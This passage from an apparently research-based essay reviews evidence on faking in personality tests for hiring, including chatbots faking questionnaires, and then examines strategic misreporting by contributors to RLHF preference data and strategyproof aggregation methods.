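With ratings, every model shifted towards the more desirable end of all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With graded pairs, only four were significant. But the scores from graded pairs usually agreed less well with the traits the researchers had assigned, though most of these correlations were still 0.50 or higher. The comparison somewhat favoured the ratings, since 60 ratings provide twice as many answers as 30 pairs.

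The matching was much better than in the experiment by Schulte and colleagues, so this is good evidence that close matching stops a faker from raising every score. It is weaker evidence that the models answered more honestly. Nominally, 12 of the 30 pairs are mixed-keyed, but all 12 contain a statement about neuroticism. For example, "Remain calm under pressure" counts as negatively keyed because calm people are less neurotic. If we score the trait as emotional stability instead, no mixed-keyed pairs remain.

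The test therefore has the usual weakness of same-keyed tests. A model that made its character better in every respect by the same amount would barely change its answers, so the shifts may be small partly because the test cannot detect this kind of faking.

Okada and colleagues compared the scores with the assigned traits using the honest answers, so the comparison can't show whether the 50 characters stayed in the right order when the models faked. Graded pairs did badly on this with people. We also can't compare the size of the models' shifts directly with the inflation figures for people, because Okada and colleagues divided each average shift by how much the shifts varied, not by how much the honest scores varied.

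### Applicants who ask a chatbot

Language models can also fake answers for an applicant. Faking well used to require understanding the job, guessing what the employer wanted and recognising it in the questions. As the test publisher Hogrefe points out, not every applicant could do this, and generative AI now makes it much easier.

In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper take two personality tests used in hiring, one that people find fairly easy to fake and one they find harder. GPT-4 did best on both. Today's chatbots are much more capable, so these results probably understate what an applicant could now achieve with one.

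Okada and colleagues' findings suggest that a chatbot would struggle to raise all of an applicant's scores on a closely matched test. But the researchers told their models to make a good impression in general, not to get a particular job. An applicant can give a chatbot the job advertisement and ask which of two equally attractive statements the employer would prefer. Matching statements on general desirability offers little protection against that.

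Chatbots could also change what faked scores predict. If Huber and colleagues are right, faked ratings remained useful because some people knew better than others what a good employee is like. A chatbot can supply that knowledge to anyone who asks. Scores would then depend partly on who had used a chatbot, and if everyone had, much of the remaining difference between applicants could be noise.

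## Job applicants and pooled studies of faking

Experiments show how far people can raise their scores when a researcher tells them to. Real applicants have more at stake, but many still answer honestly. *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm, 2022) cites estimates that about 30% to 50% of applicants fake personality tests. To measure how much faking raises scores, researchers compare applicants with people who already have the job, or test the same people once with a job at stake and once without.

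### Comparing applicants with employees

In *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998) gave a well-known rating test to job applicants and employees. Applicants distorted their answers more than employees did, and some applicants distorted theirs much more than others.

But applicants and employees may differ for other reasons. Let *T* be a group's true average on a trait and *F* the amount by which faking raises it. The gap between applicants (A) and employees (E) is then

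gap = (*T*ᴀ + *F*ᴀ) − (*T*ᴇ + *F*ᴇ)

A researcher can observe only the gap between applicants' and employees' average scores. That gap equals the applicants' faking only if both groups have the same true average and the employees don't fake at all.

Hiring can make the true averages of employees and applicants differ. Suppose an employer hires the better half of its applicants by interview, and interview results correlate at 0.5 with conscientiousness. The new employees will be about 0.4 standard deviations more conscientious than the applicants as a group. If next year's applicants are like this year's and faking raises their scores by the same amount, they will score the same as the employees, and a researcher comparing the two groups will find no faking.

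Other differences between applicants and employees can widen or narrow the gap in their scores. Watrin and colleagues point out that starting work or taking on a new role can change people's personalities, and that applicants put more effort into tests than employees do. Employees who answer carelessly may score closer to the middle of the scale, which would make applicants look better by comparison.

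### Testing the same people twice

*Do applicants fake?* compares the answers people gave when applying for a job with those they gave when later asked to take the same test honestly. A significant number had faked the first time. Because the same people took both tests, lasting differences between groups can't explain the results, but answers may still change for reasons other than faking.

Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, pooled 20 studies of this kind. People scored moderately higher as applicants, and their scores varied slightly less. The rise in scores was larger, and people's rank order changed more, when they took the test as applicants first.

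One possible reason is that people who answer honestly first remember what they said and don't want to contradict it. Average scores can also drop by chance if researchers retest only the people who got the job. Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.8 and the people hired scored one standard deviation above average. Some of them were lucky, so the group would average only 0.8 standard deviations above average the second time even if everyone had answered honestly both times, and a researcher could mistake the drop of 0.2 for faking. But people who faked their applications may repeat the same answers later to stay consistent, which would hide some of the faking.

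In an experiment with 246 people, researchers tried to separate the effect of faking from other changes between two tests. On a partially ipsative forced-choice test, scores rose by an average of 0.21 when people faked, but the researchers attributed only 0.09 of this rise to faking.

### Why one average is 0.06 and another 0.41

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to larger ones. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* is a meta-analysis of studies that compared forced-choice scores under low and high stakes, including experiments and real hiring. The average score inflation was only 0.06. Inflation was lower when the statements in each block were equally desirable, and higher for traits that mattered for the job.

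Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, found that forced-choice scores rose by an average of 0.41, nearly seven times as much. They included only studies that used matching forced-choice and rating tests, so that differences between jobs, traits or groups of people would not distort the comparison. Ratings rose by 0.75 in these studies. For traits that looked desirable in the situation, forced-choice scores rose by 0.61 and ratings by 0.99.

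Part of the difference between 0.06 and 0.41 probably comes from one very large study. A meta-analysis published in 2021 criticised the earlier one for including more than 120,000 people who had taken a test developed for the US Army. The supposedly honest group took it alongside tests that counted towards selection, and nobody told them that their answers were only for research. If both groups were trying to look good, a small difference between them is weak evidence that people can't fake the test.

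One very large study can pull a weighted average far below what nearly all the studies found. Suppose its 120,000 participants show an inflation of 0.03, and 10,000 people in all the other studies show 0.41. The weighted average is then 0.06. Only the 120,000 is a real figure, but *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* reports that some of its conclusions about test design no longer held without the large samples.

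Speer and colleagues compared honest answers with faked ones, while the earlier average included applicants who may have answered honestly. Real applicants also inflate their ratings less than participants in most experiments do. A 2006 meta-analysis by Birkeland and others found inflation of about 0.30 among applicants. Comparing the 0.06 for forced choice with the 0.75 for ratings would therefore be misleading. Comparing 0.41 with 0.75 gives better evidence that the format itself reduces inflation, though by a little less than half.

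### Real applicants, trait by trait

The 2021 meta-analysis covered 82 samples with 106,266 people. It left out studies that warned people against faking or gave them reason to doubt that their answers in the honest condition would have no consequences. If a study tested people only when they were motivated to fake, the researchers used averages from the test's manual as the honest scores. This kept more studies in the analysis, but the people whose scores produced those averages may have differed from the applicants.

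The table shows the inflation among real applicants. The figures for ratings are averages from two earlier meta-analyses.

| Trait | Ratings | Fully ipsative tests | Partially ipsative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Openness | 0.31 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

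The researchers concluded that forced choice resists faking and that faking has little practical effect in real hiring, apart from a modest effect on conscientiousness. But conscientiousness is the trait that best predicts job performance, and applicants raised their scores on it almost as much on partially ipsative tests as on ratings. An employer who selects people mainly for conscientiousness would gain little from the low inflation of scores on the other four traits.

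They also concluded that partially ipsative tests resist faking best, but the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of partially and fully ipsative tests. In experiments where the same people answered honestly and then faked, conscientiousness rose by 0.41 on partially ipsative tests and by 1.08 on fully ipsative ones, though the second figure comes from only 366 people in six samples. In experiments that compared separate groups, the order was reversed, with 0.53 for partially ipsative tests and 0.18 for fully ipsative ones. It was also reversed among real applicants, as the table shows.

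The category of partially ipsative tests is also very broad. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between cognitive intelligence and the big five* (Martínez, Lado and colleagues, 2025) lists seven features that can put a test in this category. These include giving some statements more weight, asking for only a partial ranking, adding questions that compare statements about a single trait, and leaving some scales out of the analysis. Questions about a single trait can help to reveal people's levels, but Clemans showed that leaving out a scale can't. Because the tests differ so much, we can learn little about any one of them from their average.

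### How much of the low inflation is arithmetic?

On a fully ipsative test, a gain on one scale means a loss on another, so the average score across scales stays the same however much people fake. This could explain why forced-choice tests show little inflation. Consistent with that explanation, Chawota and colleagues found smaller rises on more ipsative tests.

The results of the 2021 meta-analysis allow a rough check. Averaging its figures across the five traits gives:

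| | Ratings | Fully ipsative tests | Partially ipsative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments, same people twice | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Experiments, separate groups | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Real applicants | 0.27 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Two of the averages for fully ipsative tests are close to zero, as the sceptic would expect. The 0.38 is possible because it comes from a few small samples, not all of which measured emotional stability. Some tests also contain scales outside the five traits, and scores on those scales can fall to offset gains on the five.

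Scores on the partially ipsative tests rose by 0.23 in both kinds of experiment, so their scoring allows an overall rise. A fixed total therefore can't be the only reason real applicants' scores rose by an average of just 0.03. Applicants seem to fake less than people in experiments, since their ratings rose only about half as much. Real differences between applicants and the people they were compared with may explain some of the rest.

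The matched studies pooled by Speer and colleagues provide a better test. With ratings, scores rose by 0.75 overall and by 0.99 on desirable traits, a difference of 0.24. With forced choice, they rose by 0.41 overall and by 0.61 on desirable traits, a difference of 0.20. Forced choice removed almost half of the general rise but very little of the extra rise in the traits that people most wanted to show.

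A test that measures people's profiles well but their levels badly would produce this pattern even if it made nobody more honest. If a test registered all of any change in a person's profile but only 55% of any change in their level, and people faked just as they did on the ratings, their scores would rise by 0.41 overall and by about 0.65 on desirable traits. The second figure is close to the 0.61 that Speer and colleagues found, though the calculation is rough because scores on the two formats don't spread out in quite the same way. Matching statements on desirability might also produce the pattern by making it harder to claim every virtue at once. Inflation figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

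In *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, tests with normative scoring resisted faking better than others, even though normative scores can all rise together. This seems to contradict the sceptic, but the very large study may have affected this result too, because the army test uses pairs of statements and a statistical model that produces normative scores. The two meta-analyses also define "normative" differently. The 2021 one uses it only for tests in which each question compares statements about a single trait, and argues that the earlier one put several tests in the wrong category.

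The sceptic is therefore right that low average inflation in fully ipsative tests is no evidence of honesty. In other forced-choice tests, arithmetic could explain a good part of the advantage over ratings, but nobody has measured how much.

### Does faking make tests worse at predicting performance?

Employers don't need to know how much applicants fake if the scores still predict who will do the job well. Psychologists measure this by correlating scores with later job performance, and call the correlation the test's predictive validity.

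Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, compared honest and motivated respondents in 80 pairs of samples. The motivated respondents were told to fake in 55 pairs and were real applicants in the other 25. Depending on the trait, validity in the motivated groups was 64% to 72% of its value in the honest groups, so a correlation of 0.20 with performance would fall to about 0.13 or 0.14. Validity also fell among real applicants, including when managers rated their performance.

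Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, found a larger loss in some studies:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched studies | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Matched studies | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The unmatched comparison uses 20 low-stakes samples and 215 high-stakes ones. Its result could reflect differences between the tests and jobs studied, and matched studies are better at ruling this out. In the matched studies, scores explained about 7% of the variation in performance when stakes were low and less than 2% when they were high.

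Watrin and colleagues looked only at ratings of conscientiousness and found a smaller difference, 0.18 for employees and 0.14 for applicants, which was not statistically significant. Only ten of their 102 samples consisted of applicants, so they could easily have missed a real difference. They conclude that it is still unclear whether these tests remain valid when applicants fake.

Validity can be lower among applicants for reasons other than faking. Researchers can test employees and measure their performance at the same time, but with applicants they have to wait, and people may change in the meantime. Researchers can also measure job performance only for the applicants who were hired. If these people all scored highly on the test, their scores differ too little to predict much, even if the test would have separated them well from the rejected applicants. Statistical corrections exist,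 but they require information about who was hired, and only three of the studies Watrin and colleagues reviewed reported the share of applicants hired.

### Does forced choice protect the prediction?

Loy and colleagues recommend faking-resistant tests such as forced choice, but their comparison of low and high stakes doesn't show that changing the format would help. Low average inflation also doesn't show that faking has little effect on who gets hired. Suppose three of 100 applicants raise their scores by two standard deviations each and the rest answer honestly. The average rises by only 0.06 standard deviations, but if the three were already somewhat above average, they could take all the jobs at a company with three vacancies. Watrin and colleagues use a similar example to warn that a few fakers can decide the outcome when an employer hires the top scorers.

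The most direct evidence for forced choice comes from the matched forced-choice and rating tests that Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues pooled. The two formats predicted outcomes about equally well overall, but forced choice predicted them better when people faked. Scores on the two formats correlated at 0.73 when people answered both honestly and at 0.59 when they faked the forced-choice test. Even the lower correlation is much stronger than in the experiment with would-be project managers, where faked scores were only weakly related to honest ones.

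Huber and colleagues, however, found no clear advantage for forced choice in predicting outcomes from faked answers. Cao (2016), in *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures*, had 1,559 people fake a test of vocational interests, which measures what kinds of work people like. They exaggerated their interest in the field of the job they were supposedly applying for as much with forced choice as with ratings. Forced choice reduced only the exaggeration of interest in other fields. The test's validity fell by a similar amount in both formats. Interests are not personality traits, but the result again shows that a test can prevent some exaggeration without preventing the kind that affects hiring.

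Martínez and colleagues, including Jesús Salgado, make a stronger claim for partially ipsative tests. They report that such tests of conscientiousness predict job performance with a corrected validity of 0.39, compared with 0.23 and 0.26 in meta-analyses of ratings. If forced choice caused the whole difference, switching from ratings to forced choice would raise validity by at least half.

The figures come from different sets of studies, though, so the difference may reflect the jobs, the measures of performance or the corrections. The matched comparison avoids most of these problems and found similar overall validity in both formats. It was not limited to partially ipsative tests of conscientiousness, so it doesn't refute the claim, but it makes a large general advantage less likely.

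Martínez and colleagues also cite a validity of 0.38 from the study by Fisher and colleagues as independent support. But that figure is for combined scores on several traits, not conscientiousness alone, and it comes from employees with little reason to fake. It therefore doesn't show whether forced-choice scores still predict performance well when people fake.

### A test that doesn't need the true scores

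Researchers can't settle how much applicants fake by comparing more of them with employees, because the applicants' true scores remain unknown. A second test with instructions to answer honestly provides a useful estimate, but nobody can check how honest those answers are. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, conclude that faking lowers validity but leaves tests with some useful predictive power. They call for larger studies, more real applicants and more designs that test the same people twice.

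An employer could test directly which format better predicts job performance by randomly giving applicants either ratings or a matching forced-choice test, hiring people without looking at the scores, and comparing the scores with their performance a year later. Random assignment would make the two groups alike on average, and ignoring the scores would avoid hiring only people with similar scores. The study would have to be large, because correlations with job performance are usually small.

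Such a study would show which format predicts better when applicants really want the job, but not whether the scores reflect their traits or their understanding of what the employer wants.

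## When answers decide how an AI system behaves

An AI developer who collects people's choices mostly wants to learn what the system should do, while an employer who tests applicants wants to learn about the applicants. The values or preferences that developers build a system to follow are its *alignment target*. A contributor's answers can affect everyone who uses the system, so contributors may misreport their preferences for reasons that job applicants don't have.

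### From choices to rewards

A common way to turn choices into an alignment target is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out step by step. People see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a score *r*, its reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people choose response *i* over response *k* is

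P(*i* over *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*ₖ − *r*ᵢ))

Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the collected choices most probable. The developer then trains the AI system to produce responses with high rewards, while penalizing it for moving too far from how an earlier version responded.

As with Ana's and Ben's values, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how often people choose each response. They choose the better of two responses 73% of the time whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or −4 and −5. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the fitted rewards approach the true ones, apart from such a constant. A negative reward therefore doesn't mean that people dislike a response.

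The constant can also differ between topics. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that rewards are comparable only between items linked by similar comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, their choices can't show whether a poem with a reward of 3 is better than a recipe with a reward of 1.

A missing zero point often does no harm, because the system only needs to find the best available response to a prompt. It matters when the best response may not be good enough. If both answers to a medical question are dangerous, people will still pick the less dangerous one. A developer can include a refusal among the responses, or ask about each response separately. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds judgements of single responses to the comparisons and proves that two such judgements, each with its own cutoff, are enough to determine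 both the average reward and how much it varies. The method resembles Louviere's extra question in market research and likewise depends on people meaning the same thing by "good enough".

The size of a reward difference is inferred from how consistently people choose, as in Thurstone's model. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), choices without noise would reveal only the order of the options.

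People can also choose consistently without judging carefully. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes how choices made from a habit, such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats, can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The reward model then learns the habit, so it can give a worse response the higher reward because it is shorter.

### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose 80% of the choices used to fit a reward model favour one of two responses. Everyone might slightly prefer that response but sometimes choose the other, or 80% of people might strongly prefer it and 20% strongly prefer the other. If the developer pools the choices without recording who made them, the model's rewards for the two responses will differ by about 1.39 in both cases.

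Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data *hidden context*. In their example, a chatbot helps students in the United States apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Here is a version with invented numbers for how much each group gains or loses from the information:

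| | Share of users | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 80% | −1 | −1 |
| Low-income students | 20% | +20 | +1 |
| Average | | +3.2 | −0.6 |

In both cases, 80% of users choose the response without the information, even though the information helps users on average in the first case and hurts them on average in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always rank responses correctly by their average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

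They also prove that if people compare randomly selected pairs, the standard method instead ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context affects all responses in the same way, for example by adding the same kind of random variation to each. The two rankings can differ when a few people care much more about one response than everyone else does.

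Fitting a model to ratings would recover the average benefit if everyone reported their benefits honestly and on the same scale. But that assumption was in doubt with Ana and Ben. Even the +3.2 in the table is meaningful only if one point is worth as much to a low-income student as to a high-income one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that gives more weight to strong preferences could end up catering to the people with the most extreme ones.

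Pooling answers can cause trouble even when everyone answers honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which people had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Choices used for training | Harmful answer gets the higher reward | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
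|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious method | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious method estimates a range of possible rewards for each response and takes a value near the bottom of that range as the score. A very helpful but harmful response wins some comparisons and loses others, so its range is wide and its score is low. The pooled choices therefore contained some information about the disagreement, although the standard method had reduced that disagreement to a single number.

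### Preferences in place of values

Someone who chooses a frank answer to a medical question may value honesty or may just like short answers, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Alignment researchers nevertheless often treat choices as evidence of values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% didn't refer to a specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

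These figures probably overstate how common the practice is in the field. The sample came from papers citing four influential works, most of which are about training AI on human feedback. Researchers who cite those works are more likely to use preferences. The readers also had to interpret what each paper assumed. They agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only about half the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing.

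Some contributors may also have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should find out whether people's answers are stable before deciding how to combine them. Jacoby's survey supports this, since some people ranked freedom and equality quite differently when asked again a few weeks later. When a group splits evenly between two responses, its members may disagree, may not care, or may be guessing. A developer who wants to personalise a chatbot needs to know which, because someone who guessed has no preference for the chatbot to match.

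### A different reason to misreport

Job applicants who fake their answers usually aim for an ideal that other applicants share, such as being hard-working and calm. Contributors to an alignment target may instead want to move the result in opposite directions. For example, one may want a chatbot to talk openly about drugs, while another may want it to refuse.

Matching the options for desirability doesn't stop contributors from choosing answers that serve their own goals. Suppose a developer asks which matters more in a chatbot, respecting people's right to decide for themselves or protecting them from harm. Both sound admirable, so an applicant trying to impress someone would have no obvious answer. But a contributor who wants chatbots to discuss drugs openly would choose the first.

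A person can choose the statement that serves their goal and still be answering honestly. Their answers become strategic when a false answer serves the goal better than a true one, which depends on how the developer combines the answers.

Suppose five people rate how often a chatbot should discuss drugs openly, from 0 (never) to 10 (always), and their true views are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The developer could use the average or the median (the middle answer).

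| Ratings | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All honest: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| One exaggerates: 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Four exaggerate: 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | 5.0 | 5 |

If the developer uses the average, the person who believes 7 should report 10 to bring the result closer to 7. The others have similar reasons to exaggerate. If they all do, the average returns to 5, but people whose views were fairly close now appear deeply divided. Ratings can contain more information than choices about how strongly people hold their views, but averaging the ratings gives people a reason to misreport that strength.

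Rankings can be just as vulnerable. Suppose the same five people rank three possible rules for the chatbot, and each rule gets 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third.

| | Three people's ranking | Two people's ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | A, B, C | B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two put A last | A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
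| The three then put B last | A, C, B | B, C, A | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The two people who prefer B can make it win by pretending that A is the worst. If the other three respond by pretending that B is the worst, A wins again, but C comes within a point of winning even though all five think it is the worst.

Asking about pairs would not prevent this, because the points correspond to the Borda count. If everyone answers honestly, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, an average of 80%, while B averages 70%. If the two people say they prefer C to A, A's average falls to 60% and B gets the higher reward.

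Neither ratings nor forced choices prevent strategic answers by themselves, but changing the rule for combining answers can remove the incentive to misreport without changing the format. If the rule takes the median rating, someone who believes 7 gains nothing by reporting 10. If the only options are A and B, the two people who prefer B can't do better than voting honestly.

### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

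A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Suppose a rule has at least three possible outcomes, people may have any preferences among them, and chance plays no part. In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that such a rule can be strategyproof only if one particular person always gets their favourite outcome. The economist Mark Satterthwaite published a closely related proof in 1975.

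Gibbard's theorem covers every kind of answer, including ratings, rankings and points. A better questionnaire therefore can't avoid its result, although changing one of its conditions can.

One way to remove reasons to misreport is to limit the preferences people may have. The median works if everyone has one favourite point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they are from it. In the example, the person who believes 7 can report anything above 5 without changing the median, and a report below 5 would only move it further from 7. But someone might think a chatbot should either discuss drugs fully or not at all, because half an answer is the most dangerous. That person may prefer both 0 and 10 to 5, and could have a reason to misreport.

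Another way is for the developer to pick one contributor at random and follow that person's answer. Nobody then has a reason to lie, because a person's answer affects the result only if they are picked, and the developer then follows it. Economists call this a *random dictatorship*.

### Training that discourages exaggeration

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to training AI in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of *k* contributors compares *n* pairs of responses that the developer has selected. A response has several features, such as brevity or warmth, and each contributor gives each feature a weight. A contributor's reward from a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that contributor's weight for it. Contributors choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, but they may answer as if they had different weights. The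 developer wants the system that gives contributors the highest average reward.

One of their examples shows how a person can benefit from reporting false weights. The feature names here are invented. Person 1 cares only about brevity and person 2 only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

| | Reward for person 1 | Reward for person 2 | Total |
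|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response B, honest | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Response A, person 1 pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response B, person 1 pretends to dislike warmth | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the developer chooses A. If person 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as person 2 likes it, the developer chooses B instead, so person 1 gains 0.25 and person 2 loses everything. A similar lie works against a method designed to make the least satisfied contributor as satisfied as possible.

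A single person can do much more damage in the worst case. Suppose everyone but one contributor strongly prefers response A, and that contributor very slightly prefers B. Response B uses many bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the lone contributor claims to care enormously about bullet points, the developer may choose B, and the others would lose nearly all of their reward for the sake of that contributor's tiny gain.

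Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof training method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible average reward, where *k* is the number of people giving feedback. Their proof turns the training problem into an election and uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem. Suppose ten people each value their favourite response at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0, and the rule always picks the favourite of one person, the dictator. The other nine may value that response at almost 0, so the total is about 1. The dictator's second choice may be everyone else's favourite, which would give a total of almost 10. The rule would then achieve only about a tenth of what was possible.

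Their own method avoids this result with an additional assumption, that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. It works in three steps:

1. It estimates each contributor's weights separately, along with a margin of error.
2. It takes the median weight for each feature.
3. It trains the system to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

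Under this assumption, the system provides as much of a feature as it can if the median weight is positive, and as little as it can if the median is negative. Someone who wants more warmth can't turn a negative median positive by raising a weight that is already positive. If the developer knew exactly what weights people reported, no one could get a result they preferred by misreporting their own.

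In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices, and an error can change the sign of a median, in which case a lie might happen to help the person who tells it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove an upper limit on this gain that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the limit. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover the different ways the system could behave.

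Their bound on how far the trained system falls short of the best average reward has two parts. With *d* features, *k* contributors and *n* comparisons per person, the first part is proportional to √(*d*/*k*) and shrinks as more people contribute. The second is proportional to *k*√(*d*/*n*), so if the number of contributors doubles, each person has to make four times as many comparisons to keep this part from growing, which would be demanding for a large public exercise.

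The method also works well only if the median weight is close to the average. In the Pell Grant example, the average student benefits greatly, but the median student would rather not see the information. Using the median protects the result from people who pretend to care a great deal, but it also gives no extra weight to people who really do.

### Counting votes without counting strength

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find other strategyproof methods under similar assumptions about features and weights. They ask how a developer should combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. One method is to hold a separate vote on each question, counting only which side each person takes. Another is the random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences.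 They show that a developer can usually train a single system that gives each person the same average benefit as they would get from this lottery.

Ordinary pooled training can also be proved strategyproof, but this requires that contributors always choose the option they prefer and that the system face the same mix of questions in use as in training.

This differs from the example in which two people made B win by lying about A and C, because the votes are used differently. In that example, the developer picks one winner, so the two people can support C without ever getting it. In the setting studied by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the system keeps choosing between pairs of options, picking each option about as often as contributors did. If two of five people say they prefer C to A, the system will pick C over A about 40% of the time. The lie now harms the two people, because they really prefer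 A.

The condition that people always choose the option they prefer is just as important. Suppose Eva slightly prefers one response and would honestly choose it 60% of the time. If she chooses it every time, she looks more certain than she is and has more influence on the result. Once everyone answers this way, nobody can exaggerate further, but a developer can no longer use the inconsistency in people's choices to estimate how strong their preferences are.

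Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship, which ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, can lose almost all of the achievable benefit if a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. To see how the methods might perform with real preferences, they analysed people's choices between pairs of options on four subjects: who should receive a kidney, how a charity should distribute food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which chatbot response is better. The chatbot choices came from 2,387 contributors to a dataset called Community Alignment.

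In these data, the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the highest possible total benefit. But for the chatbot responses, each of the random dictatorship, ordinary training and a system that maximised total benefit left some people worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to prevent this by setting a minimum benefit for everyone, though this lowers the average benefit.

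These results are less conclusive than they may seem. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much that person cared, and the calculated losses assume these estimates are comparable between people. The contributors also had no particular reason to expect these rules, so their choices can't show how people would answer under them.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a weaker guarantee. They accept that people may gain by misreporting but limit how much a group can gain. If a fraction *w* of contributors have the same favourite response, then however they answer, the system should give that response with a probability of at most

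*γ*₁*w* + *γ*₂, where *γ*₁ + *γ*₂ = 1

In the strictest version, *γ*₁ is 1, and a group making up 20% of people can get its favourite response at most 20% of the time. If *γ*₁ is 0.5, the limit is 60%. Standard training has no such limit. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses and the system only maximises reward, it will always give that response, so a group can change the result completely by shifting a few votes.

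A random dictatorship would meet the strictest version, but Kim and colleagues show that a developer can't always work it out from pooled pairs. In the following example, all three pairs split evenly in both populations:

| | Half of the people | The other half | People whose favourite is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | 0% |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50% |

The system should never give response B in the first population and should give it half the time in the second, but the pooled pairwise choices are the same for both. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate which population shares are compatible with the choices and train the system to suit those shares. In this example, asking each person to rank all three responses would distinguish the two populations. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved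 Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue that developers need more than choices between two responses when contributors' preferences differ.

A developer could also train a rule so that people gain little by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this approach, which researchers have developed mainly for auctions. A program searches for the lie that would benefit a person most, then adjusts the rule to reduce that benefit. If the search misses a more beneficial lie, the rule will look safer than it is.

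### How people answer when they know a system is learning

The theory assumes that contributors work out which answers serve them best. Real people may not try, or may not know how a developer will use their answers. A few experiments have tested whether people behave differently when they know that a system will learn from them.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment in which 750 people used a music player. Researchers told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. They told the other half, without mentioning recommendations, that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences. The two groups behaved differently, for instance in which songs they liked and how long they listened. The researchers had given only small hints about how the system worked, so people seem to adapt their behaviour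 quite readily. But each person was influencing only their own recommendations and had no need to outvote anyone.

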